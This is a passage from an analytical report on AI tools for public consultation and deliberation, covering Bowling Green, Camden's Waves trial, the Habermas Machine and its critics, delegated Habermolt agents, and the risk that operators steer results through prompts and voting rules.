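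Residents agreed on many issues. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, told the *Bowling Green Daily News* in *What Could BG Be?* that over 80 percent of feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive. Warren County's *Community Preferences Analysis* (2026) reports strong support for more sidewalks, protected farmland and better-paid jobs. Residents disliked having more billboards along the interstate and tended to dislike proposals to brand the city as an "AI capital".

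The agreement weakened as proposals became more specific. Residents broadly wanted affordable housing but were more divided over rent regulation, mandates and taxes as ways to get it. They liked bike lanes, but less so if the lanes required large tax increases or took much space from cars. Since people voted on each idea separately, someone could support better sewers, new parks and low taxes without choosing between them. Cooperating on the county's budget would start with that choice, which neither Polis nor Sensemaker dealt with.

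Acting on the results has taken a long time and involved many people. Eight volunteer groups, on subjects such as housing and tourism, combined the public's votes with their own ideas. InnoEngine condensed the groups' recommendations into nine priorities. BG 2050's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) presented these to the Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April 2026. They include riverfront development, a larger convention centre and a place on the Bourbon Trail.

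The first of the nine priorities is to tell a consistent story about the region. The short summaries of the priorities mention neither sidewalks nor traffic congestion, although the county described walkability in its analysis as one of the clearest priorities in all the data. Planners are also using the votes more directly for a new comprehensive plan, which will guide decisions on zoning and public investment. For that plan, the county calculated its own consensus index, based on how evenly support was spread across the opinion groups. The county describes the result as a starting point for committees and says it doesn't replace deliberation.

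Another round of public meetings and surveys was due to start in August 2026, and the Warren County Planning Commission expects the plan by the end of 2027, according to its *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026). MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said that the real test was whether the government would act on the results. Eighteen months later, there is a clear way for the votes to inform a decision, but the county has not yet adopted the plan. The project's reputation has spread much faster than the plan has progressed, and PBS's *What Could BG Be goes nationwide* describes a follow-up with about 2,500 people from every congressional district in the United States.

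### Camden and the tools it stopped using

The London borough of Camden is the most informative case because it published what went wrong. The think tank Demos led a €1 million trial called Waves, with funding from Google's charitable arm, to combine mass online participation with deliberation by a small representative panel. Camden's part was a conversation about adult social care. Camden Council (2025) billed it as Britain's largest ever trial in participatory democracy and promised to use AI to give thousands of residents a chance to shape decisions.

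Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) describes the four phases, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. More than 1,200 residents first said online what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. About two thirds of them were women, and 59 percent had never taken part in council decision-making. The Sortition Foundation then selected a panel of 50 from nearly 800 volunteers, and 41 attended. More than 550 residents commented on the emerging findings, and 30 panel members returned for the final phase.

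The trial used three main digital tools, and none of them worked quite as planned.

| Tool | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remesh | Collecting answers and predicting which ones would have wide support | It collected the answers, but the council didn't use the predictions because of unresolved technical questions |
| PSi | Running small audio discussions without facilitators and ranking ideas | It still needed some human facilitation, and the council dropped it before the final phase |
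| KnowMore | Answering questions from a fixed set of trusted documents | Hardly anyone used it |

PSi's ranking shows that a tool can produce a result without much deliberation. The software divided the 71 distinct actions proposed by panel members among small groups over four 10-minute rounds, and dropped the least popular after each round. Each person discussed only some of the ideas, so the final ranking didn't reflect a discussion by the whole panel. The council concluded that the exercise was rushed and that it had been too early to rank the ideas.

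Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* gives a mixed account of the groups without facilitators. Some groups sat in silence at first, though they improved with practice. In surveys, 83 to 93 percent of participants felt they had opportunities to share their views. Yet one participant reported that two others had hardly said a word and had seemed nervous. People can have an opportunity to speak and not use it, so a high score on this question doesn't show that everyone spoke.

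For the last phase, the panel met entirely on Zoom. Over 12 hours it heard from experts, discussed how to fund care and wrote 28 expectations of individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. The panel had decided that 73 percent support would count as consensus. Each of the five sets of expectations received between 83 and 97 percent support, which is 25 to 29 people if all 30 voted.

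The Camden panel is good evidence that residents can agree on a text after learning about a subject together. It provides almost no evidence about AI, because its members wrote and approved the text without using a language model or predicted votes.

Many of the expectations are also easy to endorse, such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness" or "Fair & Sustainable Funding". Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), the project's report on what residents said, lists some proposals from the earlier ranking that are harder to endorse. The top one was to bring more care services in-house, which would affect the council's budget and the private firms that now provide care. The titles of the final expectations don't include it, though one expectation is for residents to lead the commissioning of services.

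On 6 July 2026 the council's cabinet received the findings with a covering report, also titled *We Care* (Camden Council, 2026). Officers asked the cabinet to note the findings and support a plan for promoting them, but said they weren't seeking a formal decision. They put the immediate cost at about £3,500. The council will use the findings in a new social care strategy, due for cabinet approval in 2027, and in a submission to the national commission on social care. It also planned to improve its information for residents and to report back to participants in autumn 2026.

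Officers found that the council was already doing most of what the panel had suggested, and took this as a sign that it needed to communicate better. The council may therefore have learned more about what residents knew than about what it should do differently. After the consultation, it still preferred meetings that are at least partly in person.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The tools in Camden and Bowling Green were mostly used by people who wanted similar things. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) addresses a much harder conflict. From April to July 2024, Konya and colleagues ran a series of online dialogues with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society groups. Around 140 peacebuilders took part, including Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians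 from the West Bank and Gaza.

The process resembled the Habermas Machine more than the other public cases did. It combined language models with *bridging-based ranking*, which, like Polis's consensus score, favours statements with support on both sides. It produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, each with at least 84 percent agreement among the participants on each side.

Any agreement of this kind during a war is remarkable, but the participants had already chosen to work for peace, often with people from the other side, so they may have agreed on much of this beforehand. They were also far from typical of either population. Demands on world leaders are easier to agree on than concessions, because the two sides can call for other governments to do more without settling anything about land, security or prisoners.

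The case doesn't show how much the language models contributed either, because the participants also went through several rounds of dialogue and no similar group worked with human drafters alone. There seems to be no published evidence that the statements changed any government's policy. They may still have helped the organizations involved present a shared position, which would be a smaller form of cooperation.

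### What governments mostly use AI for

These cases received attention partly because they were ambitious. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the full study behind the Bertelsmann Stiftung's brief, gives a better idea of ordinary use. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries, sorted by the main job the AI did. The most common was *sense-making*, which means analysing large amounts of text to find themes, group similar ideas and summarize them.

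| Function | Cases out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Sense-making | 15 |
| Virtual assistance, such as chatbots that explain how to take part | 9 |
| Translation | 8 |
| Six other functions together | 18 |

Each of the other six functions accounts for at most four cases. Two of them, facilitation of live discussions and "participation architecture", where the Bertelsmann Stiftung puts Finland's use of Polis, come closest to helping people find agreement. Together they make up at most seven of the 50 cases.

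In a typical example of sense-making, Cambridge, England, consulted residents in 2024 on design rules for its northern neighbourhoods. An AI tool analysed the comments and drafted a report, and the council's consultation team estimated it saved about half the time this work usually takes. The council didn't require residents to reach an agreement or use the tool to seek one.

Most public use of AI in this area therefore fits the summarization hypothesis. It also fits the hopes for translation in the 2020 agenda better than the hopes for mediation. Much of it would probably not qualify for funding under the Cooperative AI Foundation's standards, because it doesn't address mixed motives.

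However, the counts are better evidence of what governments want than of what the tools can do. A council with thousands of comments and two staff needs a summary, whether or not a better mediator exists. Summaries also carry less political risk, since officials can still decide what to do with them. The study found that governments had mostly adopted AI in pilots or one-off projects, so the pattern could change quickly.

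The OECD found the cases through desk research and warns that the results don't generalize to all uses of AI in participation. Such a search will miss projects that nobody wrote about, which probably include many of the failures.

### What these cases can and can't show

A case study without a comparison group can show that a process is possible, what it costs and where it fails. Camden's experience with PSi is useful evidence for any council thinking of replacing its facilitators, because a single well-documented failure can be enough to show that a tool isn't ready for a particular job.

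It is much harder to show that AI caused an agreement. In Camden's final survey, 83 percent of the panel said their view of their own role in social care had changed a lot. But they had also spent many hours listening to experts and one another, which could easily explain the change. In Bowling Green, people may have agreed about the riverfront before anyone asked them.

Some agreement is also almost inevitable in a large consultation. Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas received an average of about 260 responses each, split among opinion groups. With so many ideas, a few will score high in every group partly by chance, particularly if one group is small. Organizers could check this by asking a new random sample of residents to vote on the top 20 ideas. If support fell sharply, the likely reason would be luck or an unrepresentative turnout in the original vote.

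Finding out whether a consultation changed a decision requires knowing what officials would have done without it. Officials could write down their plans and priorities before the consultation opens and publish them afterwards. If Warren County had done this, anyone could see whether the riverfront was already among its plans and priorities. To isolate the effect of the AI, a county could also give one team of planners the AI's report and another a summary written by staff, then compare the two teams' recommendations.

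Most of what the public knows about these projects comes from the people who ran or paid for them. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* calls the Bowling Green consultation the largest town hall in United States history. Google Cloud says the turnout was equivalent to one in ten city residents, but the consultation covered the whole county, where the same turnout comes to about one in twenty. Google Cloud also reports that 83 percent of the residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. The plan didn't exist yet, so this figure measures only their expectations.

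Camden was more candid, perhaps because Demos had selected the tools and the council had less reason to defend them. Even so, its report calls the project a success overall. Google funded Waves, built Sensemaker and owns the company that made the Habermas Machine, so it also has a stake in several of the best-known efforts. There are too few evaluations by people with nothing to gain, though that doesn't make the existing results wrong.

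The OECD study, although independent, mistakenly counts everyone who took part in the Habermas Machine experiments as a member of the virtual assembly, which included only a small fraction of them.

### Whether a group statement has led to a binding decision

There seems to be no published case of a system like the Habermas Machine informing a binding decision. The OECD's study mentions the machine as research, alongside other controlled experiments. The nearest public example is the peacebuilders' statements, which were not binding.

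Of the cases here, the Uber consultation in Taiwan used the simplest software and led most directly to new rules. Unlike in the other cases, officials were involved from the start and the companies affected had to answer in public. Consistent with this, the OECD concludes from the wider literature that AI can't repair the disconnect between consultations and decisions. In its 2023 survey, fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

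Camden's panel chose its own support threshold of 73 percent, but the council didn't have to act on proposals that reached it. A better mediator alone wouldn't change this. If Camden had used the Habermas Machine and every panel member had endorsed the result, the cabinet could still have noted it and done nothing more. A council could change that by promising in advance to hold a formal vote on any proposal that reached a set level of support, or to explain publicly why it had refused.

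## Whether people accept AI mediators, and whether consensus is the right goal

Even if a council promised a formal vote on any widely supported proposal, people would still need to take part in the process that produces those proposals, and some might stay away if AI ran it. Others object that a machine built to find agreement is the wrong tool for democracy, even if its users like it.

### Reluctance before anyone has tried it

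Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, report a survey experiment with 1,850 adults in Germany, whom they recruited to match the population by age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running a public deliberation, drawn at random from these 12:

- recruiting a balanced group and identifying topics;
- summarizing content, highlighting arguments, structuring them and combining opinions;
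- checking facts, detecting disruption and monitoring tone and authenticity;
- translating, adding game-like elements and using role-play to build empathy.

The descriptions gave three of the six tasks to AI and three to people, again at random. After each one, respondents said how interested they would be in joining such a session. They also rated its likely quality, for example whether it would be fair and whether they would trust it.

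When AI did the task, interest was 0.30 points lower (about 0.15 of a standard deviation) and rated quality was 0.29 points lower (about 0.22 of a standard deviation). These effects are small. About 56 percent of the interest ratings for AI-run sessions would fall below the median rating for human-run sessions.

In an exploratory comparison of the tasks, respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarizes, structures arguments or combines opinions, which is most of what the Habermas Machine does. They rated AI about the same as people for fact-checking, a task Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought AI was less suited to.

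The most averse were people who saw large risks and few benefits in AI, and those least inclined to think it could have human traits such as a sense of humour. People with less experience of AI were also a little less willing to join. General attitudes to technology made no difference. The combined estimates for risks, benefits and human traits imply that AI involvement would lower interest by about 0.7 points for someone one standard deviation more sceptical than average on all three, and would not lower it for someone equally favourable on all three.

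Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new deliberative divide because it doesn't follow the usual divisions of education and income. It could also be hard to detect, since a panel like the Habermas Machine's virtual assembly can match the population on every demographic measure and still have too few people who distrust AI. Organizers could also recruit people based on their attitudes to AI, but that only works if enough sceptics agree to take part.

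The survey covers one country in February 2025, and opinion may have changed since. It also measured what people said about a hypothetical invitation, not whether they would turn up.

### Why people who have used the tools are more positive

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues report that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Participants also frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints and liked the process.

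Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may make people more supportive. That is plausible, but the two kinds of study also differ in whom they ask and what they ask. Participants in an experiment have already agreed to take part, so people put off by the idea of AI may be missing from the ratings. Those who rate a finished paragraph are judging whether it is clear and fair, and could like it while still objecting to AI's role in producing it. People who hear that AI will combine citizens' opinions may instead be judging whether a machine should do that at all.

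An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by inviting one random sample of people to an AI-run session and another to a human-run session on the same subject. The difference in turnout would measure reluctance to attend an AI-run session, and ratings before and after the session would show whether taking part reduced it.

Reluctance to use AI mediators matters to organizers even if it fades with use, because most people they invite will never have used one. Tessler and colleagues recommend explaining how the system works, letting people correct its predictions about them and publishing comparisons with human mediators. But explanation could also lower trust. Cohen and Kugelberg argue, in the letter that MINT summarizes, that some trust rests on misunderstanding the design. If so, a good explanation would remove that trust. Someone who hears that the machine holds an election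 with equal votes, for example, may trust it less after learning that the votes are predictions. Explaining the design would still be better than relying on the misunderstanding.

### Whether deliberation has to end in agreement

Political theorists have objected to the machine's aim as well as its methods. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the view of democracy that its design contains. His objection to the focus on agreement has roughly three premises:

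1. The machine exists to produce agreements, so it has failed if it doesn't produce one.
2. Good deliberation can end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable.
3. A tool that treats this discovery as a failure serves only a narrow version of deliberation.

He adds that the machine misrepresents the philosopher it is named after. On his reading, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement when they argue, but doesn't require them to reach it. In a 2022 article Habermas called consensus "unattainable". Any decision should also remain open to challenge, because the people who made it could be wrong.

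The second premise is hard to deny. Two sides that find out exactly where they differ over abortion have learned something, and a vague statement both could sign might hide those differences from them. The first premise needs some correction. The machine returns the winning draft even if every member dislikes all the drafts, and members can then say they strongly disagree with it, so the procedure can end without agreement. An outsider who reads only the winning statement may assume the group supported it. Organizers could prevent much of this by publishing the members' endorsement ratings beside the text.

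Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* similarly criticizes the designers for treating convergence as evidence that deliberation had worked. This criticism is fairer when applied to the evaluation than to the training, which aimed to produce statements people would prefer, not to change their opinions. But researchers who report convergence as a success need to explain why a group that stayed divided but understood itself better would have done worse.

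Tessler and colleagues reply with a broader idea of common ground from linguistics, where the term can mean what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A group statement could then record both where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would give the group an agenda for a vote or a negotiation. People might also accept a result they disliked because they thought the process was fair.

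This would meet much of the objection, but it is only a proposal. The statements in the 2024 experiments mostly expressed shared views, and nobody seems to have tested how well the machine describes a disagreement. Its training might even make it worse at this, since a reward model trained on rankings of proposed consensus statements may score a frank account of a split too low. Zaghouani proposes requiring every draft to include a "tension" line that names an unresolved conflict of values. A simple test would be to show the same groups drafts with and without such a line, then ask outsiders to predict from each draft how the members would vote.

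Volpe, writing in *Ethics and Information Technology* in 2025, is more sympathetic to the technology. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but warns that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality involved. He connects these problems to people's practical autonomy. Zaghouani takes the concern to be about people who can't contest how a system represents them, and included some of the safeguards in his own design because of it.

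Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats preferences as something to satisfy, when deliberation should help people decide what their preferences ought to be. He calls its approach to fairness utilitarian, which fits one setting of the 2022 system better than the later machine, which combines rankings instead of adding up satisfaction. Tessler and colleagues point out that designers can change the voting rule, for example to give minorities more weight. That answers a complaint about how the machine counts preferences but not one about starting from them, because every such rule takes people's rankings as its input.

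The experiments offer a partial answer, since participants' opinions changed during a session. Palomo Hernández would say this isn't enough, because the participants weren't responding to one another's arguments.

### Citizens who never meet

On this view, people in a democracy owe reasons to those who will have to live with the result, and must be prepared to hear an answer. Palomo Hernández objects that participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never had to defend a position to anyone who disagreed. *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) calls this "deliberation without citizens". A commentary in Communications of the ACM accepts the statistical findings of the Habermas Machine study but argues that the study's view of deliberation is too simple, and that wide use of the machine could undermine important benefits.

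Tessler and colleagues concede part of this, writing that fully digital methods may struggle to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that private exchanges with a mediator limit these further. But people may say what they really think if nobody in the group can judge them for it. The developers also point to the people who are left out of face-to-face meetings. Such a meeting may be very good for the 50 people in the room but do nothing for the thousands of others whom the decision affects.

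How much the missing relationships matter depends on what the group has to do next. An organization that needs a text for its website may not need its members to like one another, but neighbours who have agreed to share the cost of a fence depend on each other's goodwill for years. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the participants don't trust one another, and say that whether people need social bonds to accept and carry out a proposal is an empirical question. Researchers could test this by giving groups the same joint task and the same AI-written plan, letting only half the groups meet, and checking later who had done their share.

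The two methods can also be combined. A human facilitator could have the machine draft a statement, then edit it and bring it to a meeting for people to debate. This would answer the objection about relationships fairly well but lose much of the time saved.

### Deliberation without parties or unions

The political objection concerns who chooses and words the questions. For the experiments, the designers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate questions from them, and screened the results. Palomo Hernández argues that this conflicts with the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that members of a democratic association should control their own agenda. He notes that the examples included a question on whether reading horoscopes is good for people, but none on regulating large technology companies. Another example referred to "further" increases in corporate taxes,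 which could suggest that these taxes had already risen a lot.

He accepts that choosing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine, and that a group could bring its own. Screening the questions seems reasonable in a laboratory study, but it would be much more serious if a company or a ministry did it in a public consultation.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue that citizens usually influence governments through organizations such as parties, trade unions and social movements, which can keep up the pressure after a meeting ends. AI-assisted deliberation consults people one at a time. It may therefore give them a sense of taking part without giving them any means of making officials act, and it presents conflicts of interest as technical problems of scale or bias. They call this *depoliticization*. They also think technology companies improve their public image by sponsoring such work.

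Camden fits the first part of this argument, since the panel had no way to make the council adopt its proposals. But the council's decision not to be bound had little to do with AI, and a panel using pen and paper would have had the same problem. The argument also assumes that these tools draw people or money away from organizations, but the two authors give no measurements of this. One of their examples is a 2023 European citizens' panel on virtual worlds, whose organizers gave participants virtual-reality goggles and then ran the online session almost entirely by ordinary videoconference. The goggles were useless, but the example doesn't show that a useful tool would weaken a trade union.

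Tessler and colleagues suggest uses inside organizations, including drafting a party platform and helping to run universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations. A union could use a group statement to settle its own demands before meeting an employer. The tool would then support an organized group instead of bypassing it. Tessler and colleagues also say that the machine shouldn't make binding policy, and that its outputs are proposals for people to criticize, revise or reject. This protects people from government by machine, but it doesn't address the critics' complaint about powerless consultations.

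Palomo Hernández suggests that Google may have hoped publicity about a beneficial use of AI would soften demands for regulation. He offers no direct evidence of this motive, though the company would benefit from such publicity whatever its researchers intended.

### Fishkin's trilemma

The developers mainly argue that the machine could ease Fishkin's trilemma, the conflict between three democratic goals. These are political equality (everyone's voice counts equally), participation (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think carefully about the issue). Existing methods tend to achieve two of these at the expense of the third. A national vote offers equality and participation without much deliberation. An online forum can offer participation and deliberation, but the loudest or best organized may dominate it. A deliberative poll offers equality and deliberation, but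 only to a few hundred people.

Tessler and colleagues open with the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Patients, doctors and other experts took 20 years to agree on a system that weighs ten variables, and both medical practitioners and patient groups praised the result. The hope is that AI could make consultation of this quality much faster, but there is still little evidence that it can.

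| Goal | What AI might do | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Represent each person accurately and count them equally | Statements gave minorities at least their share in small groups, but accuracy for particular kinds of people needs more testing |
| Participation | Combine the views of thousands | The Habermas Machine has been through experiments only with groups of up to five |
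| Deliberation | Supply reliable facts and help people think | The machine does neither, though a separate reflection chatbot slightly improved discussions |

To reach 1,000 people, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. The machine would first find common ground within each of 100 virtual tables of ten people, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally across the ten clusters. This would take 111 group statements. Participants could inspect the statements at every level and see where a concern had dropped out, which is much harder if a model reads 1,000 opinions at once.

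Layers create their own problem for equality, though. If the statement at each level only followed the majority, a view could win with the support of six people at a table, six tables in a cluster and six clusters, so 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people could decide the result for 1,000 if they sat in the right places. The Habermas Machine doesn't simply follow the majority, so the risk is probably smaller, but small distortions could add up over three rounds. Random seating would help. It also isn't clear who would judge the later statements, because only the members can endorse a statement for their table, and asking all 1,000 people at every level would use up much of the time saved.

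Palomo Hernández adds that a consultation can achieve scale either by including more people or by producing arguments that newspapers, parties and associations take up. A thousand private exchanges might influence public debate less than one well-reported meeting of 50 people.

### Representatives that deliberate for absent people

Lack of time also limits participation. Habermolt, the website where each user's AI agent forms opinions and ranks statements, goes further than the Habermas Machine by letting agents take part while their users are away. The user decides how often the agent looks for new discussions, and the agent joins those for which it judges that it knows enough about its user.

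By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions, according to Low and colleagues. Delegation can thus produce a lot of deliberation from few people, but we can tell little from these figures about whether those people would recognize it as theirs. Agents with longer profiles of their users didn't write more distinctive opinions.

Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one action that may have misrepresented them. Of 91 users whose agents on the site had submitted opinions, only eight had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have checked. A correction changes what the agent does next but does not change what it already contributed to other discussions, so users of more active agents have more to correct.

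Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a single statement, using data from ten discussions. For each agent, two language models judged whether a statement represented the user better than one from a plain prompt. They separately rated, from 1 to 5, how close the statement came to a workable policy.

| Method | Beats the plain prompt (GPT / Claude as judge) | Closeness to a policy (GPT / Claude) |
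|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, as on the site | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement, with a prompt to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between representing people and proposing something definite. This makes sense, because naming a deadline or a budget gives people something to oppose. But the conclusion depends heavily on which AI model judges the statements. GPT rated the specific statement as much less representative, while Claude rated it as almost as representative and much more definite. No users rated the statements, so the size of the trade-off in people's own judgment is unknown.

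When AI agents deliberate in people's place, it is doubtful that the people themselves are cooperating. People can cooperate through lawyers and diplomats without being present, but they normally give instructions and approve the result. In the Stag Hunt, a shared statement helps because each hunter learns that the other intends to hunt the stag. If two agents endorse "we will hunt the stag" and neither hunter reads it, the hunters' expectations don't change and both still hunt hare.

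Delegation also removes the chance to learn from opponents, unless users read what the agents produce. Low and colleagues recognize this, and say that existing platforms can't yet show whether delegated deliberation changes the people the agents represent. Agents could still do the preparatory work of searching for proposals their users might accept. The users would then have to read a proposal, see who else supported it and endorse it themselves before it counted as an agreement.

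### Control over the wording

Whoever runs an AI mediator can easily influence the result without falsifying a vote. In the comparison of prompts on Habermolt's data, the same opinions produced a very different statement when the prompt included an instruction to be specific. In the Habermas Machine, members see only four of the 64 drafts. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures support for a new road, and every draft falls between 55 and 75. Even if members vote honestly and the Schulze method counts their rankings correctly, a statement at 40 can't win because it isn't among the drafts.

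The adjustable voting rule raises the same concern. Tessler and colleagues call it a transparent lever for deciding how much weight different views receive, and it is easier to inspect than a language model's internals. But an operator who could change the rule after seeing the opinions could choose the winner, so a group should settle the rule before anyone writes anything. Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree in advance on limits for such settings. His design, which he has not yet tested, would also let each participant challenge at least three clauses per round, with a larger allowance for people from small opinion groups.

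Persuasion is harder to detect, because people may rate a mediator's statement highly whether it matched their views or moved their views towards it. The reward model learned from rankings that participants gave after reading the statements. If some statements ranked highly because they had persuaded people, the model would have learned to score persuasive writing higher, even though nobody intended it.

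The team's check for slanted statements can't rule this out, because it measured positions, not how convincing the arguments were. Participants rarely felt pressured, but that isn't very reassuring, because effective persuasion often doesn't feel like pressure. The developers warn that individual coaching by AI carries an added risk of manipulation because it builds rapport.

They also ask whether people would still trust the AI in a real political contest. The losing side would have a strong reason to look for bias, and an assurance from the company that built the system wouldn't satisfy it. An organization that both sides trusted could put the same opinions through a second developer's model and publish both statements. If one supported the road and the other opposed it, that would show that the result depended on the choice of model.
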